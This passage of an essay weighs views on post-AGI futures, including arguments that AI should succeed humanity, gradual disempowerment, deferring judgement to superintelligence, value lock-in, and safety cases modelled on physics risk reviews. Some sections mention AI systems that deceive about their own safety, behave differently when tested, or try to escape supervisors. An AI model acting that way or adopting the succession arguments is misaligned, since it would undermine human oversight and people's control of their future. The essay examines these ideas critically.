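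Dividing our confidence among several views doesn't settle how good a future would be, because the answer depends on how we combine them. If we give equal weight to one view on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best future and two on which it's worth 0.8, the average is about 0.53. This averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on every view, which is hard to justify. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan, with a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one that has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. Some ways of combining the views favour the cautious plan, and another strongly favours the ambitious one.

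### Can one missing value spoil everything?

Yudkowsky made a similar argument earlier, in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that human values have many parts, and that losing just one of them could leave the future with almost no worth. In his example, an AI with nearly every human value but no sense of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. The result would be much like our trillion contented minds, except that the repeated experience would be better.

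Yudkowsky is mainly worried about an AI whose goals leave something out. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people could lose most of the possible value even if they stayed in charge and got what they wanted. Yudkowsky describes futures that are nearly worthless, while Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia would be far better than the present world even if it achieved only a small part of what is possible.

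The boredom example also assumes that hedonism is false. A hedonist who adds up pleasure would find nothing missing from an endlessly repeated moment of bliss. We would agree that this future is worthless only if we already thought that variety, or something else that repetition excludes, is essential to a good future.

### Agreeing on disasters

Given how much people disagree about ideals, it might be better to concentrate on disasters. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* observes that people seem to agree more easily on what would be a disaster than on what it would mean to flourish. This is an impression rather than a survey result, but it makes sense because extinction would defeat almost every aim people have, whether they want to raise a family, worship God or explore the galaxy.

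The agreement doesn't extend very far, though. Moorhouse and MacAskill list things that various moral views already regard as catastrophes, but few people would accept the whole list, which includes factory farming, more than 70 million abortions a year, the decline of religious faith, and capitalism.

MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to any particular ideal. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a society able to work out the answer later. In the meantime, people could at least try to prevent the disasters that nearly everyone recognizes, such as a universe full of agony. But people who agree on those disasters could still disagree completely about the trillion contented minds.

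## Would a future without humans in charge be acceptable?

Some people would reject the world of the trillion contented minds solely because no humans live in it. Others hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the shaper of the future, a view called successionism. Both sides use "replacing humans" to refer to at least three different events.

### Dying out, being ruled and changing

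- **Humans die out.** A machine might kill everyone, or people might gradually stop having children while AI systems take their place.
- **Humans live under machine rule.** People survive, perhaps in great comfort, but AI systems make the decisions that matter.
- **Humans become something else.** People alter themselves or merge with machines until their descendants are no longer human as we know it.

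In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) described a future that combines the last two. By about 2050 robots do nearly all the productive work, and taxes on robot companies pay everyone a pension. People may become machines, but they must give up their vote, pension and right to live on Earth. In return they get enough money to settle in space, where they compete with runaway companies, and whoever falls behind is likely to be broken up for parts. His earlier book *Mind Children* described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which sounds more like the first case.

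A person can accept one of these futures and reject another:

| What someone cares about most | Humans die out by choice | Comfortable machine rule | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comfort of people now alive | Acceptable if the last generation lives well | Good | Good if people benefit |
| Self-government | Perhaps acceptable, since people chose it | Bad | Acceptable if people choose each step |
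| The survival of the human species | Bad | Acceptable | Bad beyond some point |
| The best possible lives, whoever lives them | Good if the successors live better | Depends on how the machines live | Good if lives improve |

Nearly all of these people would object to a machine killing everyone. But someone who cares only about the best possible lives might condemn the killing and still prefer the world that followed.

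### The case for succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that succession is inevitable. He gave a four-step argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organization can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

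The first step of Sutton's argument is the easiest to doubt. Countries with no common view of the world have still agreed on some limits, and none has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980. However, a computer program is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. Sutton's conclusion is also vague, because he expects power to pass either to AI or to AI-enhanced humans.

Succession could be inevitable without being good, so Sutton gives separate reasons to welcome it. He says people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building one would be a triumph. He also sees a great transition in the history of the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to beings that design one another. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he recommends embracing this transition with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".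 He adds that humanity's own record is poor. Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer. Sutton accepted that change should be voluntary.

The moral argument is more developed in the work of the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to build minds with everything that matters in ours, including consciousness, love and creativity, but without our cruelty, irrational desires and ageing bodies.
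2. If we can make future generations much better off at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
3. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial beings with better lives.
4. So once we can build such beings, we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller defends the second step by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we must not make the future much worse for a small gain. For example, it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations, even though our choice would also change which people were born. Shiller argues that if we accept this principle, it's hard to explain why we needn't make a small sacrifice to make the future much better.

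He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this, and thinks people may have a right to go on having children. A few small human communities could also remain for the sake of diversity. When critics suggest improving humans instead, he replies that our bodies are hard to redesign and will always need a lot of food and space.

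The third step is weaker than it looks, because the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Artificial beings that could live in space, as Moravec's robots do, would gain almost nothing by having our planet as well. The second step requires that we lose little, but anyone who cares deeply about humanity's survival would lose a great deal if it ended. Shiller compares that attachment to bias in favour of one's own race or sex, so his argument depends on whether the comparison is fair.

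### The "worthy successor"

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, publicly promotes the idea of a worthy successor to humanity. According to TechTarget, he defines such a successor as something that surpasses all humans together in what it can do, how intelligent it is and how well it can survive, and "subsequently" in moral value too. On his podcast series, *The Trajectory*, he asks researchers how they would define one.

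The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three criteria, which seems wrong. A machine that spread through the galaxy and outwitted every rival could meet all three without feeling anything or caring about anyone. In a 2025 talk, Faggella treated consciousness as central, comparing it to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. On that view, the machine would be worthy only if it kept consciousness going. He also told TechTarget that people probably won't have much control over how humanity fades out. If so, nobody can use his criteria to choose a successor, and they would be more useful as reasons to delay building one.

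Faggella held two symposiums in 2025. The first was in June at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco, and the guests included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion, according to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, which drew on a report in Wired. Faggella told Wired that the big AI companies' incentives keep them from discussing the subject. The second symposium was in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

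Even there the guests wanted different things. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, and expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in some sense. This is survival only in a very weak sense. A library also preserves what people wrote, but we wouldn't say its authors' community lived on if everyone who could read had died.

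These events show that some influential people take succession seriously, but not how many, because Faggella organized both around the idea. Vox thinks most people would find the group's answers repugnant. That is very plausible for human extinction, but less obvious for a comfortable retirement under machines or for slow enhancement. AI Impacts' survey can't settle this, because AI Impacts combined extinction and disempowerment in one question and asked researchers what they expect, not what they would accept. Pollsters would need to describe each future separately, including whether anyone dies early and whether people could reverse the change, and ask respondents which ones they would accept.

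*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that because the risks of AI are painful to think about, people are drawn to beliefs that make our replacement by AI seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well be true of some successionists, but a comforting belief can still be right, and it is also comforting to believe that humans will always matter most.

### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

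In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. The word implies that favouring one's own species is like favouring one's own race.

The philosopher Bernard Williams answered this charge in *The Human Prejudice*. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams starts by denying that there is a neutral standpoint from which we could discover that humans matter more than other beings, or that they don't. In his view, humans matter more *to us*. Critics who would judge beings by their rationality or capacity to feel must explain why those properties count. If they answer that we care about those properties, Williams can reply that we also care about being human.

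Williams then imagines aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed us. He thinks humans who resisted would be like a people defending its culture against another that wanted to dominate or absorb it. They would be acting out of loyalty to their own group, a reason we already understand.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could appeal to loyalty in the same way. He also points out that someone can think suffering is bad without believing in a cosmic scale of importance. Grau replies that Williams is describing how our concern for humanity actually works, and that racists usually justify themselves with false claims about other races. This explains a difference between the two attitudes, but doesn't tell us when loyalty is legitimate. Grau leaves open how much being human should count, and allows that an animal might sometimes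 matter as much as a person or more.

Suppose the people of Norland live longer, happier lives than the people of Sudland, and use less land and energy. Someone proposes that Sudlanders stop having children so that Norlanders can have Sudland. Nobody will use force, and the last Sudlanders will have kind neighbours. Most people would find this proposal offensive, although it closely follows Shiller's reasoning. Sudlanders who refused would only be denying that happier people are entitled to take their place, and could still accept that Norlanders matter just as much as they do.

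Shiller could answer that we should help the Sudlanders live better instead, whereas humans might never match the best artificial minds, however much help they got. That difference is real, but the proposal doesn't become much more attractive if we imagine that Norlanders are ten times as happy, so the size of the gap doesn't seem to be why the proposal is objectionable.

The example also shows the limits of what loyalty can justify. Sudlanders may refuse to be replaced, but they may not enslave Norlanders or ignore their pain. And if Sudlanders freely chose to have fewer and fewer children, as South Koreans now do, other people might be sorry to see them go, but nobody would have wronged them. So it is fair to accuse people of "speciesism" if they would ignore the suffering of conscious machines, but not if they simply want humanity to continue.

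Vox defends humanity on similar grounds, arguing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". Conscious machines could say the same about themselves, so this argument gives us a reason to resist being replaced but gives them no reason to stand aside. Vox also criticizes the older kind of humanism that tries to keep people as they are, since humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed the shape of our jaws.

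People who are loyal to humanity need to decide which changes to it they could accept, and ancestry alone isn't a good enough test. When Sutton suggested that we could choose to see AI systems as our offspring, Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that we would be alarmed to learn that future generations would be Nazis. So if people merge with machines, we should care less about how much human DNA their descendants have than about whether they remain decent and whether anyone was forced to change.

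### What people now alive would lose

None of these three writers calls for murder. Shiller rejects force, Sutton wants voluntary change, and Moravec expected people to bring robots into their lives by buying them. But a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's agreement. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarizes a 2023 discussion in which the Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is hard to accept, because humans have driven many species to extinction, often without hostility, by clearing the land they lived on.

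In a 1995 Wired interview, Moravec said that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. But parents usually expect their children to remember them, to keep some of what they cared about and to have children of their own, and a population of robots might do none of this.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that we need other people to live after us more than we usually realize. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life, but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. In a second case, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no more people are born. Scheffler thinks many of our activities would come to seem pointless in either case. For example, a researcher might see little reason to start work on a cancer treatment that would take 50 years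 to develop.

The second case closely resembles the peaceful extinction that Shiller recommends, and it suggests that the harm to the last generations would not be small. Shiller expects artificial offspring to make up for this. Danaher takes a similar view in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful because human-like lives would continue after ours.

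That depends on what the successors did. A mathematician could leave an unsolved problem to a machine, but the cancer researcher would have no patients, and a machine might not keep up a village's songs or a family's religion. To meet the need Scheffler describes, successors would have to carry on things we value, which Faggella's criteria of capability, intelligence and survival don't require.

Some people would accept artificial successors only as a last resort. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and should be protected from extinction. But they think that if a virus or climate change were about to kill everyone, an artificial successor might be useful for preserving that value and passing it on. This is consistent with Scheffler's argument, because a machine that keeps a record of us may be much better than no successor,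 though still much worse than human descendants.

### Would the successors feel anything?

Much of the dispute depends on whether artificial minds can be conscious, which nobody knows. A civilization of conscious artificial minds might contain more joy and love than ours ever will. But if they can't be conscious, then on many views of well-being, replacing humans with them would leave a universe in which nothing good happens to anyone.

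Shiller assumes that we can build conscious machines, though he offers a brief argument. Artificial parts can increasingly do the work of neurons, so in principle we could build a being that acts as we do, for similar internal reasons. We would then have much the same grounds for thinking it conscious as we have for animals. This argument is reasonable for machines that closely copy a brain, but weaker for language models, which work differently and have learned from human writing how people describe their feelings. Shiller admits that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that an artificial mind is conscious.

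Suppose we can't tell whether a machine civilization would be conscious, and we value it at 1,000 if it is and 0 if it isn't, compared with 100 for a good human future. Someone who maximizes expected value would prefer to replace humanity if the probability of consciousness were above 10 per cent. If a conscious machine civilization were worth a million, a probability of one in 5,000 would be enough. Assigning a high enough value to conscious machines could therefore justify ending humanity for machines that almost certainly feel nothing.

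But humans and machines could also share the universe. Suppose people kept 1 per cent of the resources and could still have a future worth 100. If *p* is the probability that the machines are conscious, the choices are worth:

- humans alone: 100
- replacement: 1,000*p*
- sharing: 100 + 990*p*

Sharing is then better than replacement whatever *p* is, and better than keeping everything for humans unless *p* is zero. It also avoids an irreversible mistake, because people could give the machines more if they later learned that the machines were conscious. The comparison assumes that the machines would keep the agreement and that their lives would be good.

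We could also make the opposite mistake by keeping humans permanently in charge. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on moral standing, considers the possibility that the interests of conscious AI systems could outweigh those of humans. If they do, permanent human control could be a great wrong. Moravec saw little problem in keeping very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Sutton thinks that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that some could become more like citizens. Until we know more, it would be sensible to keep humans in existence and to avoid creating vast numbers of machines that might suffer.

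### Comfortable, but no longer in control

Benevolent machine rule is harder to judge than extinction because nobody has to die or suffer. According to The Futurist (1999), Moravec expected in a later book that people would enjoy unprecedented wealth, health and pleasure, but thought they might live like pets or animals in a nature preserve. This could be an excellent future if only pleasure matters, but it would lack something important if people also need to govern themselves, even if the machines treated them well. Like pets, people might also be unable to do anything if the machines stopped caring for them.

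Most individuals already have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments, as Sutton points out, but humanity as a whole does have influence over them. Rulers are human, they grow old, and they need millions of others to work, fight and pay taxes. Governments fall when enough people refuse. Machines that could do all this work themselves would not need people's cooperation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any machine seizing it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers, customers, voters and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and each change makes the next one easier. For instance, an automated company could use its profits to influence laws that its former workers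 can no longer afford to fight.

Moravec's pensioners are in this position. He says the vote will be one of the very few advantages humans keep, and that they will use it mainly to protect their pensions. He would also build the law into the robot companies' motives, split up companies that grow too large and require the rest to suppress any that misbehave. These safeguards might work while voters understand what they are voting on. But the companies survive by selling people art, companions and experiences more moving than anything before, and a company that can do that might also be able to change what people vote for.

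His account of how robots would enter our homes illustrates the problem. You first buy a robot that cleans, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious and seems to have your best interests at heart. A fourth has the same personality but more intelligence, and explains why something you want to do isn't what you should do, "because it loves you". Each purchase is voluntary and may be sensible for the buyer, but nobody chooses the world that results. Ullmann-Margalit's word "drifting" fits this process. Sutton's condition that change be voluntary also becomes harder to meet, because people who never buy a robot lose their influence along with everyone else.

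People can hand decisions to machines without losing control. A city might let an AI system run its hospitals, much as it might hire a manager, and vote each year on whether to continue. Its people would remain in charge in the sense that matters most as long as they could dismiss the system and run the hospitals without it. If nobody remembered how to run a hospital, the vote would give them very little control, even if patients were healthier than ever.

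## Can the judgement be left to later generations or to the machines?

A city that can still dismiss its AI managers doesn't need to know in advance whether they will serve it well. Some philosophers apply the same idea to the whole future, arguing that we don't need to know now which future is best if we can reach a position from which wiser judges could find out. William MacAskill compares us to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

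### Three ways to postpone the question

*For A Deep Reflection* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's version of the plan, from *The Precipice* (2020). Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", in which its long-term potential is safe, and then take its time to decide what it wants. He calls this second stage the Long Reflection. MacAskill described it in more detail in interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, during which nobody settles other stars or commits civilization to one path. His main reason is that even the best moral thinkers have made terrible mistakes, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery.

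If civilization could last a billion years, 10,000 years of debate would be like seven hours in an 80-year life. But security has to come first. With a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving the debate. To have a 99 per cent chance, it would need to reduce the yearly risk to about one in a million.

The debate might also go badly. Robin Hanson rejects the whole plan in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), and *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This worry is reasonable because people have often changed their moral views after living in new ways, not only after hearing arguments.

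MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of viatopia, which he sets out in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). A viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society counts as one if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. For example, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching 90 per cent of the best feasible value would qualify even if all its other possible outcomes had no value, because 0.6 × 90% = 54%.

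MacAskill contrasts this aim with utopianism, which picks a final destination, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopians have a bad record, and that with protopianism we wouldn't know which problem to tackle first when superintelligence brings many at once. He suggests that things such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe would help a society whatever its aim. He also thinks the society should keep many futures possible and let better arguments win over time. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but MacAskill no longer assumes that it must be long, because superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly.

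The list is more useful than the definition. To check whether a society passes the 50 per cent threshold, we would have to predict what its debates will conclude and how good the result will be, which is the judgement we hoped to postpone.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, would give the machine a much larger part. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this doesn't help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Three things would make it more cautious:

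- **Spread:** it can't predict what someone would want.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict each other.
- **Distance:** the person as they are now would find it hard to understand what their wiser self wants.

These should weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop us from destroying any. Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point that could replace itself with whatever people turned out to want.

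In the interviews, MacAskill called telling AI systems to work out what is right and then do it "quite a reckless thing". He would rather have them offer arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while humans make the decisions, at least for a long time. Yudkowsky's AI would start from human wishes rather than its own theory of morality, but it would still act on conclusions no human had yet reached.

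### What can wait for a superintelligence

Some people think that alignment is the only problem we need to solve ourselves, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agree about some problems and disagree about others:

| Task | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | AI will soon do far more of this than we can |
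| Governing nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably arrive late |
| Preventing a small group from seizing power | No | The group could succeed with weaker AI, then control the superintelligence |
| Setting rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | No | Governments are setting precedents now |
| Agreeing to share power between rival countries | No | Once one has won, it has little reason to share |
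| Deciding what rights digital minds should have | No | By default they will have none |

The case for sharing power early depends on nobody knowing who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of winning and controlling everything. A guaranteed 20 per cent share would give it the same amount on average, and most governments would prefer the guarantee. After the race, the winner would prefer to keep everything, so the agreement has to bind the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very difficult.

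Other tasks can't be put off because people take a long time to do them. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and the last major one on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Early choices also affect how good the later advice will be. Developers could build AI advisers that flatter politicians or ones that challenge them, and politicians might ignore those that challenge them.

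People can sometimes act now to keep a question open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement to ban sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval. Countries could sign it without knowing how humanity should use the galaxy, as long as they agreed that the first company to launch shouldn't decide.

### Would wiser judges agree?

If wise judges would all reach the same conclusion, it would matter less who they were. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people probably wouldn't converge on the right view and act on it, even in good conditions. People now agree about goods such as health and wealth, but that agreement could break down as technology lets them pursue their separate ideals much further. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as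 they do more, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

Their main argument covers two possibilities. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't care, or prefer not to learn them. If there are none, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same answer. Even two people who wanted to maximize pleasure would still need to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

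Advice from a superintelligence might not help much. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and a reliable AI tells you that after years of ethical reflection you would give the money to strangers. You might believe it and buy the present anyway.

This is a strong case against expecting exact agreement, but we need exact agreement only if very good futures are as rare as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia*. If they are more common, it would be enough for judges to agree on peace, freedom and plenty.

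Moorhouse and MacAskill find the common assumption that later humans would share our considered values, and that AI systems wouldn't, less plausible than it looks. If something about morality itself leads minds to agree, it might lead AIs to agree too, and if nothing does, shared human preferences are probably too vague to make humans agree. On their view, leaving the judgement to our descendants may differ less than we expect from leaving it to machines. But a rough agreement among humans, for instance that torture is terrible, could be valuable even if it falls far short of choosing the best possible future.

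People who never agree could still trade. One group might turn the Milky Way into a comfortable human society while another filled the remaining galaxies with as much happiness as possible, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well when both groups want every galaxy for different purposes. It can also encourage threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them in order to extort resources from someone who does. Moorhouse and MacAskill still consider trade a more promising route than universal agreement. Trade requires people with good values to hold some power, which is a reason to prevent any small group from taking control.

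### Who chooses the judges?

Yudkowsky accepts that programmers would have to choose how the AI first defines people's wishes, and that different reasonable definitions might lead to different futures. To choose fairly, he imagines advising terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake, and then following the same advice himself. Neither side could persuade the other to consult only people who share its own religion or views, so each would tell the other to consult everyone.

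"Everyone" here means the humans alive at the time. Yudkowsky would let their combined wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees later. Digital minds that didn't yet exist would have no say in the rules they would live under. But including them from the start, with one vote per mind, would give the most power to whoever made the most copies. One reader of MacAskill's essay on viatopia objects that "we" have never managed to hold such a discussion and that most of us may be unwilling to.

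Even if the right people are consulted, reflection might change them so much that they no longer speak for us. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a huge mathematical pattern will develop. Enough education might turn the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, but it's unclear why the scientist's wishes should count as the hunter-gatherer's. This is L. A. Paul's problem about transformative experience again, except that an AI predicts the change instead of the person living through it.

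Yudkowsky sees a danger in giving our present selves a veto. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, some would have been glad that slavery had ended, but even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. So a future that shocks us may be better than the present, or it may be as bad as it looks. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he leaves open whether one is necessary. His rule about distance seems a sensible compromise, though a "no" from an incomprehensible future self could also do great harm, for example by blocking a cure.

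### Lock-in could come first

Later judges can correct our mistakes only if we leave them the power to do so. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions become practically impossible to change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how a dominant world power could use AGI to make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
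2. It gives the AGI control of the police and the military, or makes their machines obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that newer versions haven't drifted, much as if American judges could call up the ghosts of the constitution's framers.

History has been full of upheaval so far, but MacAskill compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball settles. Rulers have always died, and their successors have often disagreed with them. Digital rulers might not die, and people could design new minds to share their makers' values. Leaving the judgement to such a generation would be much like making it ourselves. MacAskill expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured by its variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than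 extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a personal estimate, but locking in values this way would require only a reliably aligned AGI and someone powerful enough to use it, so success at alignment would make it easier.

Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, raises a related objection to relying on our descendants' wisdom. He argues that if careful and compassionate people end up in charge, most of the worst futures have already been avoided. The danger lies in futures where such people never get control, and leaving the moral questions to them does nothing about that danger.

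Keeping the future open may require some lock-in. MacAskill wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. An authority that could stop every unauthorized space probe for centuries would be very hard to remove if it went wrong. A narrow ban that people can amend is therefore safer than a world government with general powers to protect reflection.

### Asking the machine whether to build it

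Another reader of MacAskill's essay asks whether a safe, aligned superintelligence wouldn't be much better than humans at answering these questions. It probably would be. But to assess the consequences in advance, we have to judge how likely we are to get such a system, and we can't ask it about that before it exists. Asking afterwards wouldn't tell us much either, because a deceptive system would say we were right to build it, just as an aligned one might.

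Yudkowsky's safeguards reduce this circularity but don't remove it. His AI would stop, or call a programmer, if people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict. He also advises trusting no part of the system until it demonstrably works better than its makers do. But these checks happen after someone has built a powerful AI, when we would already depend on them working.

Weaker AI could help before superintelligence is built. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI forecasters could earn trust on questions whose answers people can check, and that this trust might extend to harder questions. Such systems could also find arguments about superintelligence for people to examine themselves. Using weaker AI in these ways is much less circular than asking a superintelligence to judge the outcome, though a good record on elections or mathematics is only modest evidence of good judgement about post-human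 lives.

Another option is to do the reflecting before building powerful AI. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are too flawed to build it yet, partly because we are bad at philosophy and don't realize how bad, and that correcting this will take a long time and may fail. This plan isn't circular, but it has the usual drawbacks of a long delay, since other dangers would remain and most people now alive might die before it ended.

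### What to keep open, and what stays undecided

People who disagree about the best future can still agree on some conditions before anyone builds superintelligence. No small group should be able to take permanent control, nobody should make a constitution that later people can't amend, and nobody should claim other star systems without wide consent. These conditions help us compare plans. Suppose two plans are equally safe, but one leaves a single company in control of the only superintelligence and the other divides control among many countries. The second is better for almost anyone who wants later generations to have a choice.

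Proposals to leave the judgement to later generations or to machines don't tell us whether to build superintelligence at all. Suppose building it soon would give us a 40 per cent chance of reaching a viatopia, a state from which society is likely to reach a very good future, and building it later would give us a 55 per cent chance. Someone who cared only about reaching a viatopia would wait, and wouldn't need to know what the best future is. But those percentages would have to come from forecasts at least as uncertain as the ones about extinction. A person of 80 might also still prefer the earlier date, because they may not live to see the later one.

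Postponing the question also favours one side or the other in the dispute over succession, depending on who eventually judges. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, that great futures are recognizably human, with the view that they must be radically different. Both sides want to prevent obvious catastrophes and could accept a period in which humans keep talking and nobody does anything irreversible. But if the eventual judges are post-human, people on the first side may feel that they have already lost, while a permanent human veto would rule out much of what the second side hopes for.

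## What should a developer have to show before going ahead?

Well before anyone judges the long-term future, someone has to decide whether the next AI system is safe enough to train. Physicists have faced similar decisions about experiments that might conceivably have destroyed the world, and they calculated the danger in two well-known cases, an atomic bomb and a particle collider.

### A bomb and a collider

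Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might start nuclear reactions in the nitrogen in the air, and that the heat would set off more reactions until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Edward Teller had assigned the problem to a colleague, Emil Konopinski.

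Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of 1946. A nuclear fire can spread only if it releases energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the energy reactions between nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy the hot gas would radiate away. Nobody had measured how readily these nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react.

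Even on these assumptions, the gas always lost energy faster than it gained it. The ratio of losses to gains fell to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the Hiroshima bomb burned about one kilogram.

The checking was less impressive than the calculation. All three physicists worked on the bomb project, and secrecy kept outsiders from looking for mistakes. LA-602 dates from a year after the first bomb test, so the people who approved that test had to rely on earlier work. Even in 1946, Konopinski and his colleagues wrote that further work was highly desirable because the argument was so complex and the experimental data so poor.

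CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was more open about the Large Hadron Collider. Some people feared that its collisions would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strange form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. In 2008 John Ellis and four other physicists published a safety review. They pointed out that cosmic rays strike the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider's particles. Over billions of years, these natural collisions have amounted to about 100,000 times the collider's entire planned programme without destroying the Earth.

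This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can see very old ones. A committee of scientists from outside CERN then endorsed the review. Most people able to check it were particle physicists, who had an interest in seeing the collider run, but anyone could read and criticize the argument.

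### What superintelligence lacks

In both cases, physicists were studying a specific mechanism whose laws many independent experiments had confirmed. Nobody has an equation that connects how a system is trained with the probability that it will turn on its makers. The equivalent of the cosmic ray evidence would be a long record of systems as capable as the new one that did no harm, and nobody can have that record before building the first.

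Unlike nitrogen, an AI system may also recognize a test and behave differently during it, so good results are weaker evidence.

Assuming the worst doesn't help here either. It reassured the physicists because the atmosphere was safe even on their most pessimistic assumptions. For superintelligence, the most pessimistic assumptions are that the system will try to escape and is better than its supervisors at everything that matters. Those assumptions leave no safety margin, so any argument that the system is safe must rely on more favourable ones, which its developers would have to prove.

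### The chance that the argument is wrong

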